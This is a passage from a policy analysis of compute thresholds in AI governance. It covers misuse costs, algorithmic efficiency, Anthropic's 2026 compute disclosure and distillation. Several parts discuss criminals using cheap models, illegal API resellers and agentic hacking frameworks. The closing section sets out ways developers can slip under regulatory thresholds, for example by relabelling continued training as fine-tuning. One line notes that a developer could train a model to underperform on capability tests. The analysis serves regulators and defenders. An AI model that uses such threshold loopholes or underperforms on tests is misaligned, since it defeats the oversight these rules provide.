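The evidence that small budgets are enough is much stronger for crimes that take place entirely on computers. Puri, who works at the research organisation RAND, used a public leaderboard to average the scores of more than 5,000 open-weight models on six tests of reasoning, mathematics and other skills. The model size needed for an average of 35 per cent fell about tenfold in a year.

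This is mainly a fall in the compute needed to run a model. It doesn't show that training compute fell tenfold, because developers often train small models on more text, and by the training formula a model with a tenth of the parameters and ten times the tokens takes the same compute to train. Puri also cautions that some developers may have tuned their models to do well on the tests.

Puri then estimated the compute needed for documented cases of disinformation, email fraud, voice cloning and sexual extortion, breaking each one down into the texts, images or recordings it would require. Puri measured the compute it took to generate these on a V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, and ran simulations to allow for uncertain details such as the length of a message. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer hardware. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would provide more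 compute than the highest estimate for any campaign.

The calculation assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for these crimes, and Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved it. Some studies cited in the paper support the assumption. In two of them, small models produced faces and voices that people recognised as fake only about 60 per cent of the time.

Puri's comparison with legitimate work is the most awkward finding for advocates of a low compute threshold. The ordinary tasks in the study, including recognising objects for self-driving cars, transcribing customers' calls and predicting the structure of proteins, all needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns. A criminal could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content with the compute for one typical academic experiment. A government that lowered its threshold far enough to cover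 fraudsters would therefore cover scientists and ordinary businesses first.

In November 2026 the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) described real attackers who rely on cheap models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs, intended for security testing, direct AI agents to look for weaknesses in a network. The NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks largely to the wide availability of these programs, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) adds that the rise extends across sectors.

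An attacker with an open model needs only enough compute to run it. One who buys access from a reseller needs no chips at all, because the model runs on somebody else's, often the developer's. No compute threshold, high or low, deals with resellers, but the developer can act against them by checking who its customers are and closing suspicious accounts.

The NCSC's account fits the premises about small budgets and falling costs, but gives less support to the idea that the attackers have a dangerous new ability. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the agency said the tools gave a typical attacker no capability that was previously out of reach. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but also easy to detect. Standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the NCSC had seen.

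Beginners may gain more than typical attackers, because in hacking, unlike laboratory work, the model can do most of the work itself. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can now write and run scripts on demand, and that even installing it is getting easier, partly because chatbots can help. Anthropic analysed how people misuse its models and concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in how well they organise the work of their AI tools rather than in technical skill.

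### Is compute the right thing to count?

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute is too poor a measure of risk to be a good basis for rules. Small models often beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Better data and training techniques explain much of the progress, and letting a model do more work when it runs can change what it can do without adding to its training compute. Researchers are also bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Hooker adds that no government had justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26, and that some known problems, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, occur in models far below either threshold.

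Comparing models by size exaggerates the point a little. Llama-3 8B has less than a twentieth of Falcon 180B's parameters, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the training formula, Llama-3 8B took about a fifth of Falcon 180B's compute. A fivefold error is still serious for a threshold meant to mark the exact point where an ability becomes available.

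Hooker's evidence supports the misuse argument but undermines the most obvious rule to draw from it, a fixed compute threshold. If small models keep improving, dangerous abilities will reach people with small budgets, and a fixed threshold will match the danger less well every year. The first filter that Heim and Koessler defend works at the frontier because it selects only a few models. If it were set at the level of compute Puri's fraudsters use, it would cover much of the software industry.

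Hooker suggests a threshold that adjusts each year to a percentile of the models released, along with an index that combines several measures of risk. The percentile would not help much against misuse, because if each year's models used more compute than the last, the threshold would rise while the compute needed for a given crime fell. An index that included tests of dangerous abilities would come closer to addressing misuse. Puri also recommends testing for abilities directly, but warns that tests go out of date quickly and that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on them.

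The biological clause in Order 14110 suffered less from this problem because it also set a condition on the training data, which let it use a threshold of 10^23 without covering thousands of unrelated models. A low compute threshold seems workable only with a restriction of this kind, and nobody has found an equivalent for fraud or hacking, where the dangerous models are ordinary ones.

### The best models and the head start

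Another objection is that the misuse argument focuses on the wrong models, since the best model would help a criminal most. Recent evidence from hacking supports this. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations that frontier models had changed the risks they face. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking exercise, on a simulated network with no planted flaw.

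Open models have tended to be weaker at this sort of task. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026. The model was competitive with the American frontier models of the time on structured hacking tasks, but not as good at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. Those American models were only one or two months older, so a criminal who used a free model had to accept somewhat worse performance but waited only a month or two longer.

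The gap may eventually matter less. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026) summarises a mathematical model by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, who compare a developer whose training budget stays at $1,000 with one whose budget starts there and grows 3.6-fold every year. The developer with the growing budget pulls ahead for a while. Later, each extra operation improves predictions by less and less, while cheaper chips and better methods keep helping both developers, and the difference in prediction errors shrinks. The researchers allow for exceptions, including contests between adversaries, in which a small advantage can have large effects. Hacking is such a contest, so their result doesn't show that a cheap model will soon be nearly as useful to a hacker as an expensive one.

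The objection is right that a policy against misuse can't ignore frontier models. But when a model runs on its developer's own computers, the developer can monitor how people use it, refuse some requests and block some customers. Nobody can do that with a downloaded model. A criminal may well find a weaker, unsupervised model more useful than a stronger, supervised one. The resellers are dangerous because they offer the stronger model while making its users harder to identify.

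The frontier also matters to misuse because the largest developers may encounter a dangerous ability first. They could then use the time before it spreads, known as the diffusion lag, to warn governments and help defenders. Heim and Pilz propose this, and it has begun to happen in computer security. *When AI leaves the lab* describes how the British government used frontier models to look for weaknesses in nine of its own organisations. A month's work cost £13,000 in tokens, and the organisations fixed every critical weakness. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports figures from Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC. Major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the Linux project had patched more than a thousand in its kernel, the core of the operating system, in one month.

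But a repair protects only the organisations that install it, and the attacks that the NCSC described three weeks later succeeded against old, familiar weaknesses. David Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, expects AI to benefit attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't mature enough to rely on. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) says that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers, presumably because a defender has to keep the system working.

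In biology, a head start helps defenders less. Heim and Pilz expect the field to favour attackers, perhaps greatly, even when defenders have better models, and Puri doubts that anyone could develop and distribute a vaccine as easily as an attacker could release a pathogen. More promising defences target the physical steps that an attacker can't do on a computer. Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) directed agencies that fund biological research to require recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. Such screening can stop an attacker whether the model they used took 10^23 or 10^26 operations to train, and whether they trained, adapted or downloaded it.

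## Algorithmic efficiency: the same capability for less compute

The arguments about accidents and misuse both depend on how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls, which nobody knows well. If it falls threefold a year, an ability that first took 10^26 operations will take more than six years to come within reach of a group that can use only 10^23. If it falls sixtyfold a year, that will take less than two years. This rate also determines how much better a large developer's models get each year without extra compute, so it matters as much to a frontier ceiling as to a capability floor.

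### One improvement, two effects

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 per cent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz and colleagues attribute such savings to better chips and better training methods. The number of operations an AI chip could perform per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Improvements in training methods halved the number of operations needed for 93 per cent accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

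A developer can benefit from this in two ways. One who is satisfied with 93 per cent can have it for less money, which is the access effect. One who keeps spending $1,000 gets a more accurate program, which is the performance effect. In the notation used earlier, i dollars buy f_h(i) operations, and these yield a performance of

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions rise over time, so a given performance p requires less spending i, and a given amount of spending achieves higher performance. On a graph of performance against spending, the first effect shifts the curve to the left and the second shifts it upwards.

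Together, the two effects let a capability spread while the leader stays ahead. Pilz and colleagues imagine a frontier company, a smaller firm and a private individual, each with a fixed yearly budget. As efficiency improves, the company can afford Capability X first, then the smaller firm, then the individual, but the company's models keep improving too. By the time the individual has X, the company has abilities that nobody had at the start.

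Leading developers also spend more on each new generation of models. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in compute in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Few others could match that increase, so it adds to the leaders' advantage, but it doesn't stop existing capabilities from spreading.

Someone worried about misuse will mostly fear the access effect, and someone worried about accidents the performance effect. A fixed compute threshold prevents neither.

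### How long a capability takes to spread

Suppose that a capability first appears in a model trained with F(0) operations, and that better methods divide the compute needed to reproduce it by the same factor, g, every year. After t years the capability floor is

F(t) = F(0) / g^t

An actor who can afford B operations has to wait until F(t) has fallen to B. Solving for t gives the diffusion lag:

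T = ln(F(0)/B) / ln g

The table applies this to a capability that first appears at 10^26 operations. The last column shows the effective compute, by the same date, of a developer legally limited to 10^26 operations per training run. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since the start, here 10^26 × g^t.

| Floor reaches | If g = 3 | If g = 10 | If g = 60 | Effective compute of the capped developer by then |
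|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years | 10^27 |
| 10^24 | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years | 10^28 |
| 10^23 | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.7 years | 10^29 |

The bottom row, 10^23 operations, matters most for misuse because the 16 H100 chips that MIRI's draft agreement leaves unmonitored could perform that many in about five months. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a group with a tenth of another's budget can reach the same capability only one year later.

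Attackers have budgets in dollars, though, and chips are getting cheaper too. Pilz and colleagues give a rate at which the same money buys about 1.4 times as many operations each year. For someone with a thousandth of the original developer's budget, falling chip prices cut the lag from 6.3 years to 4.8 if g is 3, but only from 1.7 to 1.6 if g is 60.

The last column shows that a fixed cap does not keep frontier models as they are. By the time small groups can reproduce the original capability, the capped developer can build a model that would once have taken a thousand times the compute the cap allows. The value of g affects only the date this happens, because the factor that divides the floor also multiplies the developer's effective compute.

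The cap still slows the developer at the frontier, but it has proportionally less effect when methods improve faster. Training compute for the largest models has roughly quadrupled each year, so without a cap effective compute would grow by a factor of 4g a year. On a logarithmic scale, the capped developer keeps about 44 per cent of that growth if g is 3, 62 per cent if g is 10 and 75 per cent if g is 60.

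### When the gains stay secret

All this assumes that everyone gets the same methods at the same time, but leading companies have become reluctant to publish theirs. Pilz and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which described the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. A leading company's discoveries now reach others mainly through leaks, employees who change jobs and outsiders who find the same thing independently.

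A simple way to add secrecy to the formula is as a delay. If outsiders learn each method d years after the leader, the floor they face is F(0)/g^(t−d), and their lag becomes

T = d + ln(F(0)/B) / ln g

With tenfold progress and a two-year delay, the group with 10^23 operations waits five years instead of three. The floor falls two years later, but at the same rate. If some methods never reach outsiders, their g is smaller and they fall further behind every year.

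Keeping efficient training methods secret delays misuse, but it also makes the frontier harder to supervise. A government that doesn't know how efficient a company's methods are can't infer much about a model from the size of its training run. A company with unusually good secret methods could even lead the field while staying below a compute threshold.

### Why estimates run from 3 to 60

Barnett cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year, which comes from studies that measured different things. The low end is from Epoch AI's work on language models released between 2012 and 2023, which Ho summarises in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the models' sizes, training data and dates, and found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. They considered only pre-training. A later calculation with updated data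 gave a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 64 times a year, which includes Barnett's high end of 60.

The high end comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (Scher, 2025). Scher used estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and fitted a line through them. The slope shows how fast the minimum compute needed to reach that score was falling.

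The median slope was 16-fold a year, and the average with Scher's subjective weights was 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60. One line, based on six models released within seven months, suggests that the compute needed for a score of 45 fell about 30,000-fold a year. Without that line, the same weighted average is about 25-fold.

One commenter objected that the results depended on xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had probably used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods and were therefore easy to overtake. Scher repeated the analysis without them and still got 44-fold for the average and 16-fold for the median, and the commenter withdrew the point. Other problems remain, because developers may have trained later models to do well on the benchmarks, and reasoning models score higher partly because they use more compute when they run. Even so, the commenter agreed that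 3 was too low for this kind of progress and predicted that the compute needed to reach one high score would fall roughly thirteenfold over the next year. Scher's overall estimate is 20, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 200.

Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train and did better on the tests. If that pace lasted a year, the compute needed for the same capability would fall about 40-fold.

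A third approach tries to separate the quality of the methods from the amount of compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many models and benchmarks on a single scale of capability, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then described each model's capability, C, as

C = k log F + b

where F is its training compute, b is the quality of its methods and k is the number of points gained from more compute alone. With logarithms to base 10, if b rises by Δb points a year, then

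g = 10^(Δb/k)

Since k is in the exponent, small errors in it have large effects. In an invented example where b rises by ten points a year, g is about 3 if k is 20, 10 if k is 10 and 46 if k is 6. Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but not in methods, and these are scarce. As Scher points out, Ho and colleagues had only 12 of them, all from Meta's Llama families. Their main result was 6-fold a year, but it varied from 2 to 50 between families, and an alternative calculation gave 20.

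In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho reviews all of these studies, including his own, and has little confidence in any of them. His first study wrongly assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill, a critic, calculated that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower. Ho's best guess, counting all stages of training, is that efficiency grows 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2- to 50-fold. That seems a sensible central figure, though Ho adds that his guess might change from day to day.

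Several estimates are also close together at the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three between about 3 and 4, from Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a study of AI prices. But the price study mostly concerns the cost of running models, so it only weakly supports a figure for training.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from using one word for two kinds of progress. Scher distinguishes catching up, which means repeating an existing result with less compute, from progress at the frontier. Catching up is probably faster, because followers know that the goal is achievable and can learn from the leader's model as well as its published methods. The capability floor falls at the catch-up rate, so 10 or 20 is a better planning figure for misuse than 3. The capped developer in the table has nobody to copy and gains only at the frontier rate.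 That rate is harder to measure, because doing so requires knowing how well old methods would have worked with far more compute than they ever received. If it is lower than the catch-up rate, the right-hand column of the table is too high and the leader's advantage shrinks over time.

### Improvements that need a large budget

Using a constant g also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, found that the savings from some of the most important methods vary with scale. Earlier work had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. When Gundlach and colleagues removed individual innovations from small models to measure their contributions, they could account for less than a tenfold gain, and other studies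 added less than another tenfold. Together, that is less than a hundredfold, or about 1.5-fold a year at most.

Much of the missing gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which almost all current language models use. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trends for both designs to 10^23 operations gives a total efficiency advantage of over 20,000 times. This is a long extrapolation, because none of the experiments used more than 10^18 operations.

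In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted innovations by whether their benefits depend on scale. They measured each by its compute-equivalent gain, the compute a model needs without the innovation divided by the compute an equally good model needs with it. In the transformer's original translation tests, one version took 3.3 × 10^18 operations to match or beat a rival that took 7.7 × 10^19, a gain of more than 20, and another comparison gave a gain of over 50. They credited mixture of experts, a sparse design, with a gain of about 7, mostly in very large models.

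They then trained small language models of two sizes. Three improvements that they expected to work at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. The ones they expected to need scale made the smaller model worse and gave roughly no net gain in the larger. The experiments therefore support the distinction, but the big gains come from other people's results. Josephson (2025), one of the co-authors, suggests in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that innovations that depend on scale have produced perhaps 99 per cent of all the gains. Josephson acknowledges that the test models had only about 165 million parameters and that the study left out later stages of training and improvements in data.

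If most gains need scale, the floor should fall quickly at first and more slowly later. Methods that work well at 10^25 operations will help bring a capability down from 10^26, but some of them will do little for someone working at 10^23. The actual lags would then be longer than those in the bottom row of the table, which is reassuring about misuse. However, gains from better training data may not follow this pattern, and Ho suspects that data account for much of the recent progress.

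What counts as "large" also changes over time. Training the bigger of the original transformers took 2.3 × 10^19 operations, which a single A100 chip could perform in under two days at half its peak speed. An innovation that needed a leading laboratory's budget when it was new may be affordable for almost anyone a few years later.

### Would a compute cap slow the research too?

Researchers need compute for experiments, so a strict limit might reduce g. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this idea on 36 pre-training innovations used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used for all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it. The transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute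 because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, though some of these needed many chips for a short time.

About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to the number of operations used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. A limit of eight H100 chips gave a similar result. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

This seems to conflict with Josephson's view that the biggest advances need large amounts of compute to develop and validate, but the two count differently. Barnett gives every innovation equal weight and leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so developing an idea and knowing that it works takes more compute than Barnett's count suggests. However, the transformer, the most valuable idea on Josephson's list, ran on hardware far below Barnett's limit of eight H100s. Such a cap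 would not have prevented its invention, although it might have kept researchers from seeing how good it was.

The compute needed to develop algorithmic innovations is also growing. For innovations whose experiments took a significant number of operations, the number rose about 2.5-fold a year, and if that continued, the typical figure would be 10^24 by 2028. A cap might limit this research by then. It might also push researchers towards methods that need little compute, which people worried about misuse would especially want to avoid.

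Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains why a capped developer would probably gain less than companies' own figures suggest. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations one year and a better one with 3 × 10^25 the next. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so it reports an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times. If it had tried the new methods at the old scale of 10^25, the old methods might have needed only 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, and a developer under a cap would get this smaller gain of 2.5 times. Davidson is discussing whether AI systems that improve their own algorithms could set off very rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips. He expects the correction to be small because companies probably measure their gains every few months, before compute has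 grown much.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

AI companies normally keep their training compute secret, but on 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that many took considerably less. McCandlish also wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude.

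IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the rest of the argument, which is that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms and that, as AI does more of the research, progress may speed up even if training runs hardly grow. McCandlish concluded that regulators should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. McCandlish admitted that the disclosure hurt the company competitively, but said the issue had become too important for it to keep the information to itself.

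On the same day, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to another Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks algorithms have improved so fast that total training compute is now a much poorer guide to ability than pretraining loss. A developer might even stay at the frontier in future without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one run, though it would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

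Because of gains in training efficiency, some of the most capable models in the world may fall below the 10^26 threshold used in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold of 10^25. McCandlish expects that change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If so, Anthropic is an example of how secrecy can allow a leading developer's compute to give little idea of its models' abilities.

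McCandlish said "most" and named no models, so the strongest may have taken more than 10^26. The statement also covers only released models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has three unreleased models, and that the latest scores 186.3 on the company's version of Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. The statement doesn't cover OpenAI or Google either, because McCandlish does not know their training figures.

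The news started an argument on the forum LessWrong about international agreements. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called it "really bad news" for proposals that depend on verifying compute, and noted that McCandlish had confirmed on X that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. The main example was Plan A. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) recommends both Plan A and MIRI's agreement as lasting ways to control AI development. According to backslashN, Plan A would let researchers publish better algorithms because inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters may become dangerous sooner, or may already be dangerous.

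Another user, 2001zhaozhao, drew the milder conclusion that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause could not last as long. This user separated two possible lessons, that frontier models take less compute than people thought and that better algorithms are easier to find. By the lag formula, the second is much worse. If a frontier model takes a third of the compute people had assumed, all later dates come earlier by a one-time shift of ln 3/ln g years, which is one year if progress is threefold a year and about six months if it is tenfold. But a government that plans for threefold progress and gets tenfold loses more than three of the 6.3 years it expected to have before the floor reached 10^23. Publishing every algorithm would also remove the delay that secrecy provides.

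McCandlish's disclosure is some evidence for both lessons. GPT-4 took more than 10^25 training operations in 2023, and most of the far more capable Claude models of 2026 took less than ten times as many. Additional training compute can't explain much of the difference in capability.

This doesn't mean that unmonitored clusters are already dangerous. The 16 chips that MIRI's agreement would leave unmonitored would need about 400 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 40 years to perform 10^25. The agreement would also ban training above 10^24 operations, so training a model with a tenth of McCandlish's figure would still use ten times the limit. The disclosure undermines a fixed threshold of 10^26 far more than an agreement like this one, though it suggests that governments would have to lower the agreement's limit sooner.

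Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the effect on agreements depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. Nesov reads the statement as consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having taken more than 10^26 operations. If the first Fable 5 model took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, repeating it today would still take 10^26. Nesov also doubts that Anthropic will stay below 10^26. The company has postponed pre-training of its next frontier model until January 2027, and Nesov guesses that the run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations.

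## Distillation and copied weights

Better training methods lower the cost of a capability gradually, but a developer can save much more at once by starting from a model that someone else has already paid to train. One way is to copy the model's parameters, or weights. Another is distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. Distillation complicates compute thresholds because training the student can use little compute even when training the teacher used an enormous amount. It also ties the capability floor to the frontier, since nobody can distil an ability that no existing model has.

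### From the teacher's answers to the student

The developer begins with prompts that cover the skill it wants, such as a set of mathematics problems. The teacher answers them, ideally showing its reasoning, and the developer throws away the bad answers. The student then trains on the rest much as it would on any other text, and each adjustment makes the teacher's next token more likely. In symbols, training reduces

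L = −Σ log q(x_t)

where x_t is the teacher's token at position t and q(x_t) is the probability that the student gave it.

This is looser than what Hinton, Vinyals and Dean meant by "knowledge distillation" in 2015, as Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* In their version, the student trains to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. If the teacher gave "doctor" 60 per cent and "nurse" 30, the student trains towards both figures, so it learns more from each token. Companies that sell access to a model don't reveal enough for this, so an outsider generally needs the weights. The looser version needs only text. DeepSeek used it to make small students of its R1 model, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026).

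Distillation can require only a modest amount of text. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model, which gave them 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on these examples. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was paying for an expensive answer once and reusing it many times.

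Fine-tuning and distillation often go together, but they are different. Fine-tuning can use any material, while distillation means training for any length of time on material from another model. DeepSeek did both when it made the R1 students by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's text. A developer can also reuse part of a model, for instance by copying a small model's weights into a larger one and training the added parts.

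Copying a whole model requires no training. The copy has every ability of the original, including any that nobody has noticed yet, but needs as much memory and compute to run. A distilled student model is usually smaller and needs less of both, and its abilities come only from the teacher's answers and whatever other training it has had.

### What the student keeps

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares R1 with its Qwen students on competition mathematics (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

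| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept most of R1's performance. The smallest still solved most of the MATH problems, but its score was just over a third of R1's on AIME and less than half of R1's on GPQA.

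About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. By the training formula, training a 32-billion-parameter student on that many tokens takes about 7.7 × 10^20 operations. The 16 H100 chips that MIRI's draft agreement leaves unmonitored could perform these in a little over a day. But distillation added a skill to a Qwen model that Alibaba had already trained on 18 trillion tokens, using about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, nearly as many as R1 took.

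The savings are also much larger for narrow skills than for general ability. Epoch AI found that the R1 students needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given GPQA score, and several orders of magnitude less to reach a given MATH score. It tentatively guesses that the saving across a broad range of tasks is several-fold, but probably less than tenfold. Epoch would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. Small students tend to be worse at recalling facts, and developers may train them with particular benchmarks in mind, which makes their scores look better than their general performance.

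This difference favours misuse. Someone who wants help with one kind of crime can benefit from the larger saving, while a company that wants a model as generally capable as frontier models gets the smaller one.

Distilled models learn ways of reasoning as well as correct answers. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026) found that they reason more flexibly than both the models they started from and models trained only by reinforcement learning. The distilled models more often tried several approaches to a problem and commented on their own reasoning.

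A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models distilled without permission do not match the full performance of the original. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity abilities of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. A student model can surpass its teacher if it also gets other good training. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was better than the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of this to distillation from Opus inside the company.

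Training on a strong teacher's answers sometimes makes a student worse, though, for reasons researchers don't understand well. Distillation also can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning, because a model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating those takes most of the compute.

### Counting a student's compute

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists distillation among the uses of compute that improve a model but that existing measures miss. An example shows how much can depend on the counting rule. Suppose that a developer trains a student with 30 billion parameters from scratch on a trillion tokens, all written by a teacher with 500 billion active parameters. Training the teacher took 10^26 operations. The formulas for training and inference give:

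student's training ≈ 6 × 3 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^23

writing the tokens ≈ 2 × 5 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 10^24

Writing the material therefore takes more than five times as much compute as training on it.

| What counts | Total operations | Share of the EU's 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training only | 1.8 × 10^23 | 2% |
| Also writing the trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^24 | 12% |
| The same, if the teacher wrote ten trillion tokens and the developer kept the best tenth | 1.02 × 10^25 | 102% |
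| The student's training, writing a trillion tokens and the teacher's training | 1.01 × 10^26 | 1,012% |

The European Commission uses the first total to decide whether the student is a general-purpose model. The threshold is 10^23, so the student qualifies and its developer has to document it. The Commission counts compute cumulatively to decide whether the model poses systemic risk, so it uses the second total, or the third if the developer discarded nine tenths of the tokens. It never uses the last total, because its guidelines exclude the training of a teacher.

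They also exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download, because that data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. If the trillion tokens were public, the student would be the same, but its cumulative total would fall from 1.2 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^23.

If the student starts from another developer's weights, the Commission would include the compute used to train them in the student's cumulative total. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has used about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, which would bring the total to about 3.9 × 10^24. However, a company that modifies another developer's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Training on the trillion tokens uses about 7 per cent. Including the compute used to write them would raise this to about 44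 per cent, but for a model without systemic risk the Commission counts only compute that directly changes the parameters. Training on 4 billion tokens would use about 0.03 per cent. The Commission accepts that few modifications may reach a third at present, and its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to spare most developers these duties.

Which total to use depends on the purpose. A student with 30 billion parameters is unlikely to be as capable as its teacher, so counting the teacher's 10^26 operations would exaggerate what it can do. If distillation reduces the compute needed for a given level of general ability a few-fold, the student is roughly as capable as a model trained from scratch with somewhat less than 10^24 operations, which happens to be close to the second total. The first total is more useful for estimating whether an attacker has enough resources, because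 the teacher may generate the tokens on its developer's chips. The attacker would then need money or a stolen account to generate them, but not a cluster.

### Ways under the threshold

In early 2025, before the Commission published its guidelines, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) described four ways to build a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold. One uses more compute when the model runs, and the other three reuse earlier training.

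A developer can train a model to just below the threshold, then keep training it and call the extra work fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning towards the threshold once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. They derive this figure from published scaling data, in which 14.4 per cent more compute reduced prediction errors by 2 per cent, about the smallest improvement researchers could distinguish from chance.

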